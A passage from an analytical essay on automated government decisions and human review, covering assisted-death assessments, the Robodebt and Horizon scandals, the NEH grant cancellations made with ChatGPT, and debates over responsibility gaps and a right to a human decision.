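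If only the patient can appeal an approval for assisted death, appeals would probably stop none of the 120 wrongful approvals, because the patient asked for the approval. The fault that makes the approval wrong may also prevent an appeal, since a patient who lacks capacity may not understand that anything is wrong, and a patient under pressure may be afraid to say so. The state could let relatives appeal, but some patients have none, and others are being pressured by a relative.

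### Thirty minutes or twenty seconds

Good review takes time. Reviewing 10,000 cases for 30 minutes each takes 5,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for three full-time reviewers. One Israeli officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target marked by Lavender. At that rate, one person could review 10,000 cases in about 56 hours, or a week and a half of full-time work.

*Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) argues that an agency with enough staff to review every decision properly would not need automation, because those staff could make the decisions themselves. Clyde expects organisations to cut review to a minimum instead. The argument is strongest for mass programmes. Robodebt involved 866,857 possible overpayments. Spending half an hour on each would have taken about 433,000 hours, or a year's work for some 260 people, and removed much of the saving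 that made the scheme attractive.

The argument that a state lacks the staff for human review is much weaker for assisted death. The Netherlands had 10,341 reported cases in 2025, so a half-hour check of each one before the death would have taken about three full-time reviewers, or several times that if they also visited the patients. This is a small addition to the time that two doctors already spend on each case. A state that let software approve these deaths because it lacked staff would save very little money.

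No experiment described here has established that 30 minutes is enough. A reviewer can spend an hour on a file and still accept a false entry if nothing else in the file contradicts it. But 20 seconds is too short to read most files, so an agency that plans for that pace has ruled out meaningful review.

### Conditions for effective review

An independent first judgement has the most direct experimental support of the conditions that might make review effective. The reviewer reaches a provisional decision before seeing the program's recommendation. Green cites experiments by Green and Chen, and by Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in which similar arrangements improved how people used a program's advice. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance, so staff may resist them. The participants were laypeople doing short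 tasks, and a judge or doctor with a long file may behave differently. The method is easy to try, however, because an agency only has to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a view.

Reviewers also need access to the evidence itself. Support for this condition comes from real agencies and courts, not from controlled tests. The Allegheny staff could compare a wrong score with other records, and the most successful bail judges seem to have used facts that the algorithm lacked. But most judges who had the same facts gained nothing from them. Explaining how the program works does not replace evidence about the person, and Green cites one study in which people who could see how a model worked became worse at spotting its mistakes.

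Reviewers can correct a program's errors only if they have the power to overrule it. Arkansas nurses and Australian aged-care assessors could see that a result was wrong but could not change it. The judges in Angelova's study had this power, but most of them used it badly, so it is not enough by itself. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override, which Green lists among the measures that still need evaluation. This requirement may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the program easier than disagreeing. Requiring a short reason for every decision, including decisions to agree, would avoid that imbalance.

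The case for a suspensive appeal, which puts a decision on hold until it is reviewed, rests on argument and legal experience. The high reversal rate in American capital cases suggests that such appeals can catch many errors, but those prisoners opposed the decision, and many had lawyers. Such an appeal therefore suits executions and the loss of benefits, but not the approval of an assisted death, which the person has requested.

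Planted test cases are files with known errors that an agency mixes into a reviewer's normal work. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Planted cases could help because people tend to miss things they rarely see. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching pictures for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. A reviewer of the 6,000 approvals would meet an error only once in 50 files. The experiment is a good reason to try planted cases in government offices, but it does not prove that they would work there, because judging a file differs from searching a picture.

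Planted cases would at least measure performance. Out of 20 planted errors, the careful reviewer would catch about 16 and the deferential one about four, a clear enough difference to act on. Distinguishing a reviewer who catches 80 per cent from one who catches 70 would take a few hundred planted errors. The agency must make sure that no planted approval is carried out. Planted files also test only how someone reads, so they can't measure how well a reviewer would notice a patient's fear in conversation.

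Auditing how often reviewers override a program is also a reasonable proposal, but it has no direct experimental support. European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement as a warning that nobody is really deciding. Green objects that calls for overrides only give the appearance of quality control, because people tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. In the example of 6,000 approvals, the careful reviewer halts about 272, or 4.5 per cent, and the deferential one only 24, or 0.4 per cent, so a low rate is a good reason to investigate. But a reviewer who halted 272 approvals at random would have the same rate as the careful one and would catch only about five of the 120 errors. The judge in Dane County rejected a quarter of the tool's recommendations, yet seeing them did not measurably improve accuracy. An audit therefore has to establish whether the overrides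 were right. One way is to give a random sample of cases, including some that the reviewer let through, to independent examiners who do not know what the program or the reviewer decided.

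## Who answers for a wrongful automated decision?

Suppose a program wrongly ends a man's health cover, an official who has one minute per file confirms the decision, and the man dies because he cannot afford insulin. His sister might want an explanation, a change of policy or minister, money for his children, and a prosecution. These are four kinds of answerability, and they differ in how much they depend on identifying a person who made the decision.

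Giving reasons requires a record and somebody who can interpret it. The agency could tell the sister which entry in the file ended the cover, even if no official had chosen that result. Political responsibility falls on whoever had power over the system, such as the minister who approved it, even if that person never saw the file. The usual penalty is losing office or votes, which works badly when the victims are few or unpopular.

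Compensation requires someone who can pay, such as the state, and a legal rule that makes them pay. Under strict liability, which many countries apply to defective products, the claimant must prove the harm and its cause but not that anyone was at fault.

Criminal guilt depends most on a named person, because a prosecutor must normally prove that the defendant did something forbidden with a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. British courts can also convict an organisation of corporate manslaughter if its senior managers ran it so badly that somebody died. However, the statute exempts a public authority's decisions on public policy, including how it allocates money, so it might not cover a minister's choice to automate. Lord Falconer's argument against banning AI from assisted dying relied on criminal guilt, because his bill named the doctors who had to make the assessment.

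### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines undermine the usual reasons for blaming people. We hold a machine's operator responsible because the operator knows how it behaves and can control it. If it malfunctions despite correct use, we blame the manufacturer. But a machine that learns while in use changes its own rules in ways that the manufacturer cannot foresee and the operator cannot inspect or correct in time. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed, so society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which no person is responsible.

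In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. If the designers warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. Even if they gave no warning, a truly autonomous weapon may make choices that they neither intended nor predicted. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose this target. Punishing the weapon makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

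Critics such as Deborah Johnson reply that people decide whether to build and use these systems, and can decide in advance who will answer for them. People can also know that a system is unpredictable. A driver who knows her brakes sometimes fail cannot excuse a crash by saying she did not know they would fail that morning. Similarly, a minister who introduces a program that nobody can predict is responsible for taking that risk with other people's lives.

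Armies already hold commanders responsible for shells that miss, but Sparrow thought it unfair to hold them responsible in the same way when a weapon chooses its own target. The disagreement is about whether someone responsible for taking a risk is also responsible for the particular harm that follows. For example, an agency might test a program thoroughly, find that it makes one dangerous error in 100,000 cases, and adopt it because humans make more. If such an error then kills someone, it seems wrong to call anybody a killer. But the agency can still explain the error, the minister can defend the program's adoption in parliament, and the state can compensate the family.

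The gap therefore seems real but narrow. It mainly concerns blame and criminal guilt, and it arises only when people took proper care before using the system. It did not arise in Robodebt, where the program applied a simple rule and officials had legal warnings about it. In such cases many people each contribute a little, and it is hard to prove who knew what.

### Blaming the nearest human

Blame can also fall wrongly on a person who had little control over the system that failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. A car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash, and in Elish's comparison, the human operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers by taking the blame.

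One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators acted on this false information, and early accounts stressed their mistakes. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots handled the plane badly, but they had to take over suddenly with confusing information, and automation had left them little practice in flying by hand at that altitude.

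Elish's cases are consistent with some operators deserving blame. The official who confirmed the end of the man's health cover should answer for ignoring an obvious mistake in the file. But the manager who allowed a minute per file should answer for mistakes that nobody could find in a minute. A law that requires a human signature without giving the signer time or authority creates a moral crumple zone, because the signer can be blamed for a decision they had no control over.

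Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for meaningful human control that could help ensure someone is answerable for a system's decisions. Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. For example, a home-care program meant to meet people's needs should change its result when a person loses a foot. Under the *tracing* condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who helped design or use the system. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

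Having a person approve every result is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet these conditions. The Arkansas nurses were present, but the formula failed to track their patients' needs. But the conditions are hard to measure, because designers and users may have conflicting reasons and the theory does not specify how much understanding tracing requires.

### "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT"

In a dispute over research grants, the government attributed any discrimination to a computer program. No lives depended on the money, but the case tested whether officials can disclaim responsibility for a program's output.

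The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, cancelled more than 1,400 grants in April 2025. The president had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). Agency staff rated existing grants for links to DEI and sent the list to two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up that year to cut spending. Neither man had experience awarding grants. One of them, Justin Fox, took grants that the staff had not linked to DEI and pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT. He asked it whether each grant related "at all to DEI" and requested a yes or no with an explanation under 120 characters.

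Fox did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT would interpret it. Neither man read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibition and for an edition of ancient Roman laws. The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no link to DEI, but said the decision was theirs. They rejected his advice. DOGE then sent the termination letters from an outside email account, with McDonald's typed signature.

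On 7 May 2026, McMahon (2026), a federal judge in New York, ruled for the scholars in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government had suggested that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's, not its own. McMahon answered that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", so the Constitution treated its output as the government's. The government could not identify any case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning and spared the grant. Fox had also defended some of the results under oath, which weakened any claim that they were not his.

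The court ruled against the government on three grounds. The government violated the First Amendment by ending grants because of the views it associated with them and because the Biden administration had awarded them. It violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by selecting grants according to characteristics such as race, religion and sex. Finally, Congress had given DOGE no power over the grants. The court rejected the excuse that the program was responsible. A clerk who compiled the same list by hand would have broken the same rules, so the judgment does not give anyone a right to human review or stop agencies from using language models.

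The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. McMahon's ruling does not bind other trial judges. An appeal court could also reverse her without deciding who answers for ChatGPT, for example by finding that her court lacked jurisdiction over disputes about grant money.

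DOGE's method failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition. Congress had told the agency to support work on minority and tribal communities, but the prompt made such subjects a reason to cancel. The method also failed the tracing condition in the strict sense, because the man who used the tool did not understand how it would apply the key term. McMahon nevertheless attributed the result to the government. This rule is sensible because officials could otherwise avoid responsibility by learning as little as possible about their tools. It also avoids the difficulty in *Pintarich*, where Australian judges looked for an official's mental process before recognising a decision.

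McDonald was partly a moral crumple zone. The letters carried his name and listed his address for urgent questions, although DOGE had made the choices. But he also bears some of the blame, because he let DOGE use his name even though he knew that some of the reasons made no sense.

Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, notes that the government's use of a language model to sort the grants helped the scholars in one way. The prompts and answers recorded the government's motive in plain words, which courts rarely see in discrimination cases. An official who had sorted the grants by instinct might have left no such evidence. Ascher concludes that agencies should use language models only where accountable officials can check the output properly.

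### Post Office Horizon

Human judges corrected a decision made with software in the grants case, but in the Horizon affair judges and juries helped to make the wrongful decisions. Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's state-owned Post Office from 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches. Their contracts made them responsible for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office demanded that they cover any shortfall Horizon showed. Faults in the software could create shortfalls when no money was missing. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, called the helpline to report a shortfall of about £2,000, followed the instructions and saw the shortfall double on her screen.

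Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them, acting as investigator and prosecutor in cases where it was also the supposed victim. Some defendants went to prison, and others lost their homes or went bankrupt. Many never had a full trial because they pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft, which could have sent her to prison.

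A rule of evidence made the accusations hard to fight. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, said it considered it impractical. Courts then went back to presuming that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. If a defendant produced such evidence, the prosecution had to prove that the machine was reliable.

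This presumption is reasonable for a simple machine whose faults are easy to see. A large accounting system can work correctly at thousands of branches and still fail at one, and the evidence of that failure is in error logs that the defendant does not have. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more data before her trial in 2010. That year, Fujitsu and Post Office staff recorded a fault at about 60 branches and noted that it could affect legal cases, but her jury did not hear about it. The judge sentenced Misra, who was pregnant, to 15 months in prison.

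A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the affair, and that at least 59 others had considered suicide. The inquiry relied largely on accounts from families and survivors, and nobody can establish the cause of each death with certainty.

Matthias's responsibility gap does not explain Horizon, since the software did not learn and people at both organisations knew about some of its faults. The sub-postmasters are a clearer example of Elish's moral crumple zone than pilots or nuclear operators, because they could neither inspect the central records nor repair the system. Human review did not protect them either. The judges and jurors had the authority to acquit but lacked the information they needed for meaningful review.

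### Redress and reform after Horizon

Courts eventually overturned convictions after independent examination of the Horizon software. Alan Bates and 554 other claimants sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 a High Court judge found that the early version of Horizon had not been remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate the software's reliability or disclose what it knew, and had in effect made defendants prove that no money was missing.

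Case-by-case appeals were slow, and many victims did not want to face another court. In May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute, and Scotland passed its own law. This probably cleared a few people who had stolen money. Ministers accepted that risk because delay would have left many more innocent people with criminal records. Legislatures rarely overturn court verdicts, and less famous victims of faulty software cannot count on the same remedy.

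Bates and the other claimants settled their case for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left them about £20,000 each on average. The government later set up more generous schemes, which had paid well over £1 billion by autumn 2025. People with quashed convictions can choose a fixed sum of £600,000 or ask for an individual assessment. Most of this money comes from taxpayers, though Fujitsu has accepted a moral duty to contribute.

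Establishing criminal responsibility has taken much longer. By 2025, police had identified several suspects but charged nobody, and they planned to wait for the inquiry's final report before seeking decisions on charges. Thousands of victims could receive compensation without anyone determining who had committed crimes.

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption about computers between January and April 2025, but the consultation did not itself change the rule. In 2020, Paul Marshall and several computer scientists had proposed that a party relying on a computer record should first disclose its known faults, security checks and audits. Critics fear that courts would then need an expert for every text message and breath test. The ministry suggested exempting such routine evidence, which seems workable. A prosecutor whose only evidence of theft comes from an accounting program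 should at least have to produce that program's error log.

### Missing records

The outcome of many of these disputes depends on records. When the scholars sued over their grants, the government first produced 27 documents and presented them as the complete record. They contained nothing about ChatGPT or who had chosen the grants. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the government produced about 3,700 more after the judge ordered a proper search. It withheld another 96 as legally privileged until the judge ordered it to hand those over too. The scholars had the support of national associations and several law firms. Without such support, a person challenging the loss of a weekly payment would probably have had to accept the first 27 documents as the full record.

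In the Horizon affair, a barrister warned the Post Office in August 2013 that someone had apparently given an instruction to shred the minutes of calls about the system's faults. An agency that may have to defend itself has a motive to keep few records, so the law should not leave the choice to it. A useful log would preserve the input, the program version, the output, and the name of anyone who adopted or changed that output. Misra waited more than ten years for a court to clear her, so the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short.

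Courts can also encourage agencies to keep better records by holding missing records against them. If an agency cannot show how its program reached a result, a judge could presume the result was wrong unless the agency proves otherwise. This would sometimes help a person who did not qualify for the benefit, but with income support that error is less harmful than denying someone who did.

### Trade secrets and contractors

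Even a complete log may not explain a result if a company keeps the program's code secret. In a 2019 law review article, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal objected that American courts too often denied defendants access to the source code of software that had produced evidence against them. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), for instance, a California appeal court refused a murder defendant access to the code of a program that had linked him to DNA from the crime scene. In 2021, a New Jersey appeal court ordered access to the same company's code under conditions that kept it confidential.

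The New Jersey approach is better because it allows the program to be examined while still protecting the company from competitors. The code alone would not be enough in every case, though. With a language model, an expert would also need the exact prompt and model version, and would have to run many similar cases to see how the answers varied.

Katyal doubted that governments would act and wanted companies to adopt codes of conduct, publish assessments of their systems' effects and protect employees who report wrongdoing. The Horizon affair supports protecting such employees. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC in 2015 that staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied. But he spoke out years after most of the convictions, and a legal system should not depend on engineers being willing to come forward.

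Using a contractor also makes it easier for the agency and the supplier to blame each other. The agency can claim that it relied on the supplier's expertise, while the supplier claims that the agency chose the rules and made the decisions. Under its contract with Fujitsu, the Post Office could request only a limited amount of detailed transaction data each year without an extra charge, which gave it a financial reason not to examine more. An agency can avoid this by signing only contracts that give courts and affected people access to the evidence. It should also remain liable to the victim for the whole loss and recover the supplier's share afterwards, so that the victim does not have to work out which of them was at fault.

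### Officials' immunity

The scholars sued the DOGE employees only in their official capacities and won an order cancelling the terminations. McMahon awarded no damages and did not order the government to pay the grants immediately. Suing officials personally is difficult in the United States. Courts usually protect them from damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established, and few precedents concern new uses of software. The Supreme Court has also made it nearly impossible to bring new kinds of constitutional damages claims against individual federal officials. In England, a claim for misfeasance in public office requires proof of bad faith, so carelessness is not enough.

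Some immunity for officials is reasonable, because an official who could lose her house over an honest mistake might refuse every difficult request, or follow the program every time because departing from it would be harder to defend. But protecting officials doesn't require leaving victims without compensation, a distinction Michigan's highest court recognised when it let the people accused by MiDAS sue the state itself. Where an automated decision has caused a death, the family should likewise be able to claim from the state without first proving which official was at fault. Prosecutors can still pursue any individual who acted recklessly or lied.

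## If a machine errs less than people, is there still a case for a human decision?

A program that made fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced would be harder to condemn than Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon, which made many. Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), argues that people should have no general right to a human decision where software suits the task.

Huq, a law professor in Chicago, first asks what a right to a human decision could mean. People choose a program's purpose, its training data and the facts it considers, so every automated decision already contains some human judgement. The right therefore adds something only if it guarantees human judgement after the program has classified the person. Huq considers four possible reasons for such a right and rejects them all.

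### Four reasons for a human decision

Accuracy is one reason to want a human decision, though no legal system promises that every decision will be correct. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means accepting that a few convictions will be wrong. Huq thinks that software will often make fewer errors than people in tasks that both can do. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that letting a program choose whom to release would cut repeat offending from 20 to 10 per cent. He considers it a serious problem of equality if a program's errors fall mainly on one racial group, but he thinks a more error-prone official would not solve it.

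Another reason for a human decision is that people should be able to take part and explain themselves. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. One conscientious official investigated and found the error. Huq accepts that her case is troubling but argues that if everyone could appeal to a person, some would give false explanations, officials could not always tell, and people with more money or education would probably appeal more often. He also cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them. If a program ignores a relevant fact, he would rather correct the program for everyone than just one person's file.

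This reply works better for forecasts than for false records like Taylor's, which human reviewers seem better at correcting. The total number of errors also matters less than who suffers them. If human appeals prevented ten wrongful evictions but gave 15 ineligible people a small payment, the number of errors would rise but the harm would probably fall.

Huq's third topic is the demand for individual treatment. Many people think the state should give reasons and should not judge anyone by group statistics. He replies that courts often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, and that a program's designers supply their reasons in advance. He sees nothing wrong with using general statistics to make predictions, but he is more cautious about using them to assign blame. If a laptop shows a blue screen 90 per cent of the time, its owner can guess while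 out that it is blue now, but a friend who sees it has a better kind of evidence, because she would have noticed another colour. Group statistics likewise stay the same whether or not a particular person obeys the law, so punishment based on them does not deter anyone. Huq does not think this supports a general right to a human decision, because most government programs make predictions.

Finally, Huq considers harm to society as a whole. Automation makes state action cheaper, so the state may act more often. He concedes that there could be an obligation to keep a person involved in drone strikes if this slowed the growth in strikes without seriously harming a war effort. Programs also give more power to organisations that are already powerful, but he doubts that individuals could correct this imbalance by separately asking for human review.

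He proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the program must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he admits the details need more work. Industry standards seem a weak test for life-and-death decisions, because suppliers have a large part in setting them.

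Huq also says that machines are unsuitable where data are lacking, where there is no measurable outcome to predict, or where the decision has a moral element. These limits rule out machines for more decisions than his conclusion might suggest. Whether someone deserves to die for a crime is a moral question, and there is no reliable record of which patients asked for death under pressure from relatives.

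### Inconsistent judges

Human judges also disagree with one another. *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein (2021), is named after their term for unwanted variation between judgements. It describes a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The judges all agreed on a prison term in only three cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges chosen at random differed by 3.8 years on average.

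*Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) reports that among the 15 most active judges in one Social Security office, one granted fewer than 10 per cent of disability benefit claims and another more than 90 per cent. Unless their caseloads were extremely different, a claimant's income depended heavily on who heard the case.

Noise can be as harmful as bias, which is error in a consistent direction. The average squared error equals bias² + noise². Suppose five years is the right sentence for a certain crime, but half the judges give three years and half give seven. Their bias is zero and their noise is two, so their average squared error is four. A program that always gives six years has a bias of one and no noise, so its average squared error is one. But a program that always gives eight years has an error of nine, which is worse than the judges' error.

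Consistency helps only if the common answer is close to the right one. Mandatory death sentences were consistent, for example, but that did not make them right. Huq cites evidence that differences in sentencing between federal judges roughly doubled after the Supreme Court made the sentencing table advisory, and that being assigned a harsh judge could add six months to a sentence. This evidence shows that sentencing became less consistent, but not that the earlier sentences were right.

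Kahneman and his colleagues mostly recommend ways to improve human judgement, such as having several people assess a case independently on a common scale before they discuss it. Their evidence is a good reason to limit discretion, but it does not show that a program should make the final decision.

### Automated government and empathy

Coglianese argues that American administrative law can accommodate a largely automated government. An agency that fines a company for storing food at the wrong temperature must show that its thermometer is accurate, but does not have to explain how it works. He thinks an agency could justify a learning program in the same way, by explaining its purpose and showing that it performs at least as well as the current procedure. To test the program, the agency could have officials decide a random sample of the program's cases and ask experts to examine the disagreements.

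He relied partly on the courts' habit of deferring to agencies on technical questions. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of statutes, but it has not abandoned all deference. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, points to a 2025 case in which the Court deferred to an agency's environmental analysis. A more basic problem with the thermometer comparison is that no instrument can check an assessment of how much care a disabled person needs, the way a second thermometer can check the first.

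Coglianese also thinks that the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* overlooks whether anyone has listened to the person affected. A program that reduces errors and costs would pass it easily even if nobody had. He suggests that courts consider a "right to human empathy" rather than a right to a human decision, which would preserve all the faults of human judgement for the sake of one virtue. Automation would free officials from paperwork, giving them more time to listen to people and help them.

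This would improve many benefits offices, but sympathetic officials with no power, like the home-care nurses in Arkansas, can do little about a wrong decision. The official who listens should at least be able to suspend the decision and send it to someone who can change it.

### Judgement by someone who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a reason for human judges that does not depend on accuracy. They argue that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be open to judgement. A judge who sends someone to prison could one day be a defendant, and knows what it would mean to lose ten years with one's children. A program cannot understand the punishment in this way because it has no life to lose.

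Huq questions whether human judgement is more dignified than a machine's. A hurried official may be contemptuous, and the applicant has to expose private failings to a stranger. He mentions Woebot, a therapy program that some users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. This argument is strong for welfare benefits, since many claimants would rather get the money without an interview. It is much weaker for a death sentence, where whether anyone took responsibility for the killing matters far more than avoiding embarrassment.

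If dignity depends on judgement by an equal, an execution or a long prison sentence needs a human decision in every case. For a weekly payment, it is enough that the claimant can ask for a human decision. A judge's signature on the program's result would not be enough, because the judge would not have judged the person.

### Mercy and unforeseen exceptions

Huq argues that a hope for mercy cannot support a right to a human decision because nobody is entitled to mercy. But a person can have a right to ask for mercy without a right to receive it. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone sentenced to death the right to seek a pardon or a lesser sentence. That right would mean little if the request went to a program that could consider only a fixed list of grounds.

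Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws are general and some cases do not fit them. In those cases, he thought, a fair judge decides as the lawmaker would have if he had known the facts. Suppose a pension stops when someone has been abroad for more than 28 days, and a flood strands a woman overseas for 40. A program that stops her pension has applied the rule correctly but defeated its purpose. If its designers measure accuracy by how often it follows the rule, they will count her case as a success, so the program can make mistakes like this and still have a very low error rate.

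A language model might identify the flood as relevant. Somebody would still have to decide whether it should be allowed to depart from a statute, and each departure would be the kind of moral choice that Huq himself would keep from machines.

The woman can explain what happened, so human review on appeal is enough if her pension continues in the meantime. An assisted death needs a human decision in every case, because the patient will not appeal against an approval. In both cases, it is not enough that people wrote the rule, since they cannot foresee every circumstance.

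### Refusing an order

In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. A military court sent him to prison for five years, and other commanders carried out the order. His refusal did not prevent the killings, but a government that needs thousands of people to carry out an unjust order risks many of them refusing. Obedient machines reduce that risk because the government needs far fewer willing people.

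Coglianese counts the reduction of "slippage and shirking" by officials as an advantage of programs. In ordinary administration it usually is, because a caseworker who ignores the law may do so out of laziness or prejudice. But replacing officials with programs also removes the possibility that an official will refuse an unjust order.

The power to refuse can also protect injustice. In 1955, an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a 14-year-old Black boy, and the men later admitted the killing to a magazine. Huq notes that a political system can place its power to correct the law outside individual decisions. Independent courts and legislatures can make some of these corrections, but usually too slowly to stop a massacre.

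Under the argument from refusal, enough people must have the practical power to stop a program, including some whom the government cannot easily replace. An official does not have to read every pension file. For lethal force, however, people must be able to refuse before each attack, because an appeal would come too late and the people who wrote the rule may be the ones giving the unjust order.

### One error in every case

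A mistake in a program can affect every case, not just those handled by one official. Suppose officials decide 10,000 cases a year and get 3 per cent wrong, which is 3,000 errors in ten years. A program deciding the same cases usually gets 1 per cent wrong, but in one of the ten years a faulty update raises its error rate to 25 per cent. It makes 900 errors in the nine good years and 2,500 in the bad one, for a total of 3,400, which is 400 more than the officials.

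Like an error, a correction to a program can affect many cases. Caputo points out that it improves every later case, while overturning one adjudicator's decision does little to improve the next one. If monitors found and fixed the faulty update within a month, the program would make about 300 errors that year and 1,200 over the decade.

This concern therefore calls mainly for people who test each update, monitor results and can stop the program. If the decisions are about money, these people can reopen the cases from the bad month. Decisions that cause death still need an independent human check beforehand, even if the program is usually better.

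### A capacity test with a 1 per cent error rate

In an invented example that combines these positions, a country receives 10,000 requests for assisted death a year, and 2,000 of the patients lack decision-making capacity. A program gets 1 per cent of the capacity assessments wrong and psychiatrists get 3 per cent wrong, and the two are never wrong about the same patient. All the patients meet every other condition for an assisted death.

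| | Program alone | Psychiatrist alone | Both must find capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approvals | 40 | 120 | 0 |
| Wrongful refusals | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Total errors | 100 | 300 | 240 |

If the country can choose only one assessor, the program is the better choice on numbers alone, because it prevents 80 wrongful deaths. Its 40 wrongful approvals would still include people whom a psychiatrist would have saved. On Huq's view, their deaths would not by themselves show that the system was unjust, because every system makes mistakes. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's reasoning, however, implies that a lower error rate would not make up for the lack of a human judge.

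But the country can use both the program and psychiatrists. If both must find capacity, no patient dies because of a wrong assessment, though 240 are wrongly refused. A longer assessment by another psychiatrist could resolve the 400 cases in which the two disagree. If that assessment is right 90 per cent of the time, 16 wrongful approvals and 24 wrongful refusals remain. The combined procedure then produces 40 errors, compared with 100 by the program alone, even though psychiatrists working alone are three times as likely as the program to be wrong.

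The benefit depends on the two assessors making different errors. In practice, they would probably share some errors, and perhaps more if the psychiatrist saw the program's answer before reaching a conclusion.

Psychiatrists would also provide a safeguard that the table leaves out, because they could object or refuse to take part if a government lowered the program's threshold to save money on care.

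In reality, there is no accepted standard for capacity, so the 1 per cent error rate would be as hard to establish as the accuracy of Nitschke's proposed test. Huq's own conditions would therefore rule out letting the program decide alone.

### AI that reviews officials

AI could also add review where there is now little or none. Caputo argues that modern government has become too complex for courts, legislators and the public to understand, so they mostly check whether officials followed the right procedure. AI could search large records, explain an agency's assumptions and find similar cases with different results.

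Such tools could also check decisions that nobody appeals. Coglianese reports that the Social Security Administration handles up to 2.5 million disability claims a year. If a program compared them all and flagged the 1 per cent that looked most inconsistent, officials would have up to 25,000 cases to re-examine. A missed error would leave the claimant no worse off than without the program, and a false alarm would take up some of an official's time. This makes AI much safer as an additional reviewer than as a replacement for the person who decides.

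Caputo attaches conditions to the use of AI in government:

- An agency would keep a dossier on each system, with its purpose, data, test results, changes and the officials responsible.
- An update that significantly changed results or reasoning would require public notice and an explanation, and a full rule-making procedure if it in effect changed the rule.
- Courts would presume the technical parts of a decision reasonable only if the agency had audited the system properly, and people could still challenge specific faults.
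- People would make the choices that depend on values, such as how to balance safety against access to a drug.

Caputo also recommends auditing human reviewers at random and having them give written reasons for the most serious decisions. No government has tested the full scheme. He acknowledges that it will fail if the cost of audits grows as fast as the complexity of the systems, because the dossier would then only add paperwork. The reviewing program may also share the faults of the program it checks, particularly if both use the same language model.

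### Whether people accept automated decisions as fair

In surveys, acceptance of algorithms does not simply decline as the stakes rise. In 2018 the Pew Research Center asked American adults about four uses of algorithms. More respondents considered automated analysis of job interviews unacceptable (67 per cent) than risk scores for parole (56 per cent), although parole affects a person's freedom. A parole board still makes the decision when it uses a score, so respondents who accepted the scores were not necessarily accepting an automated decision.

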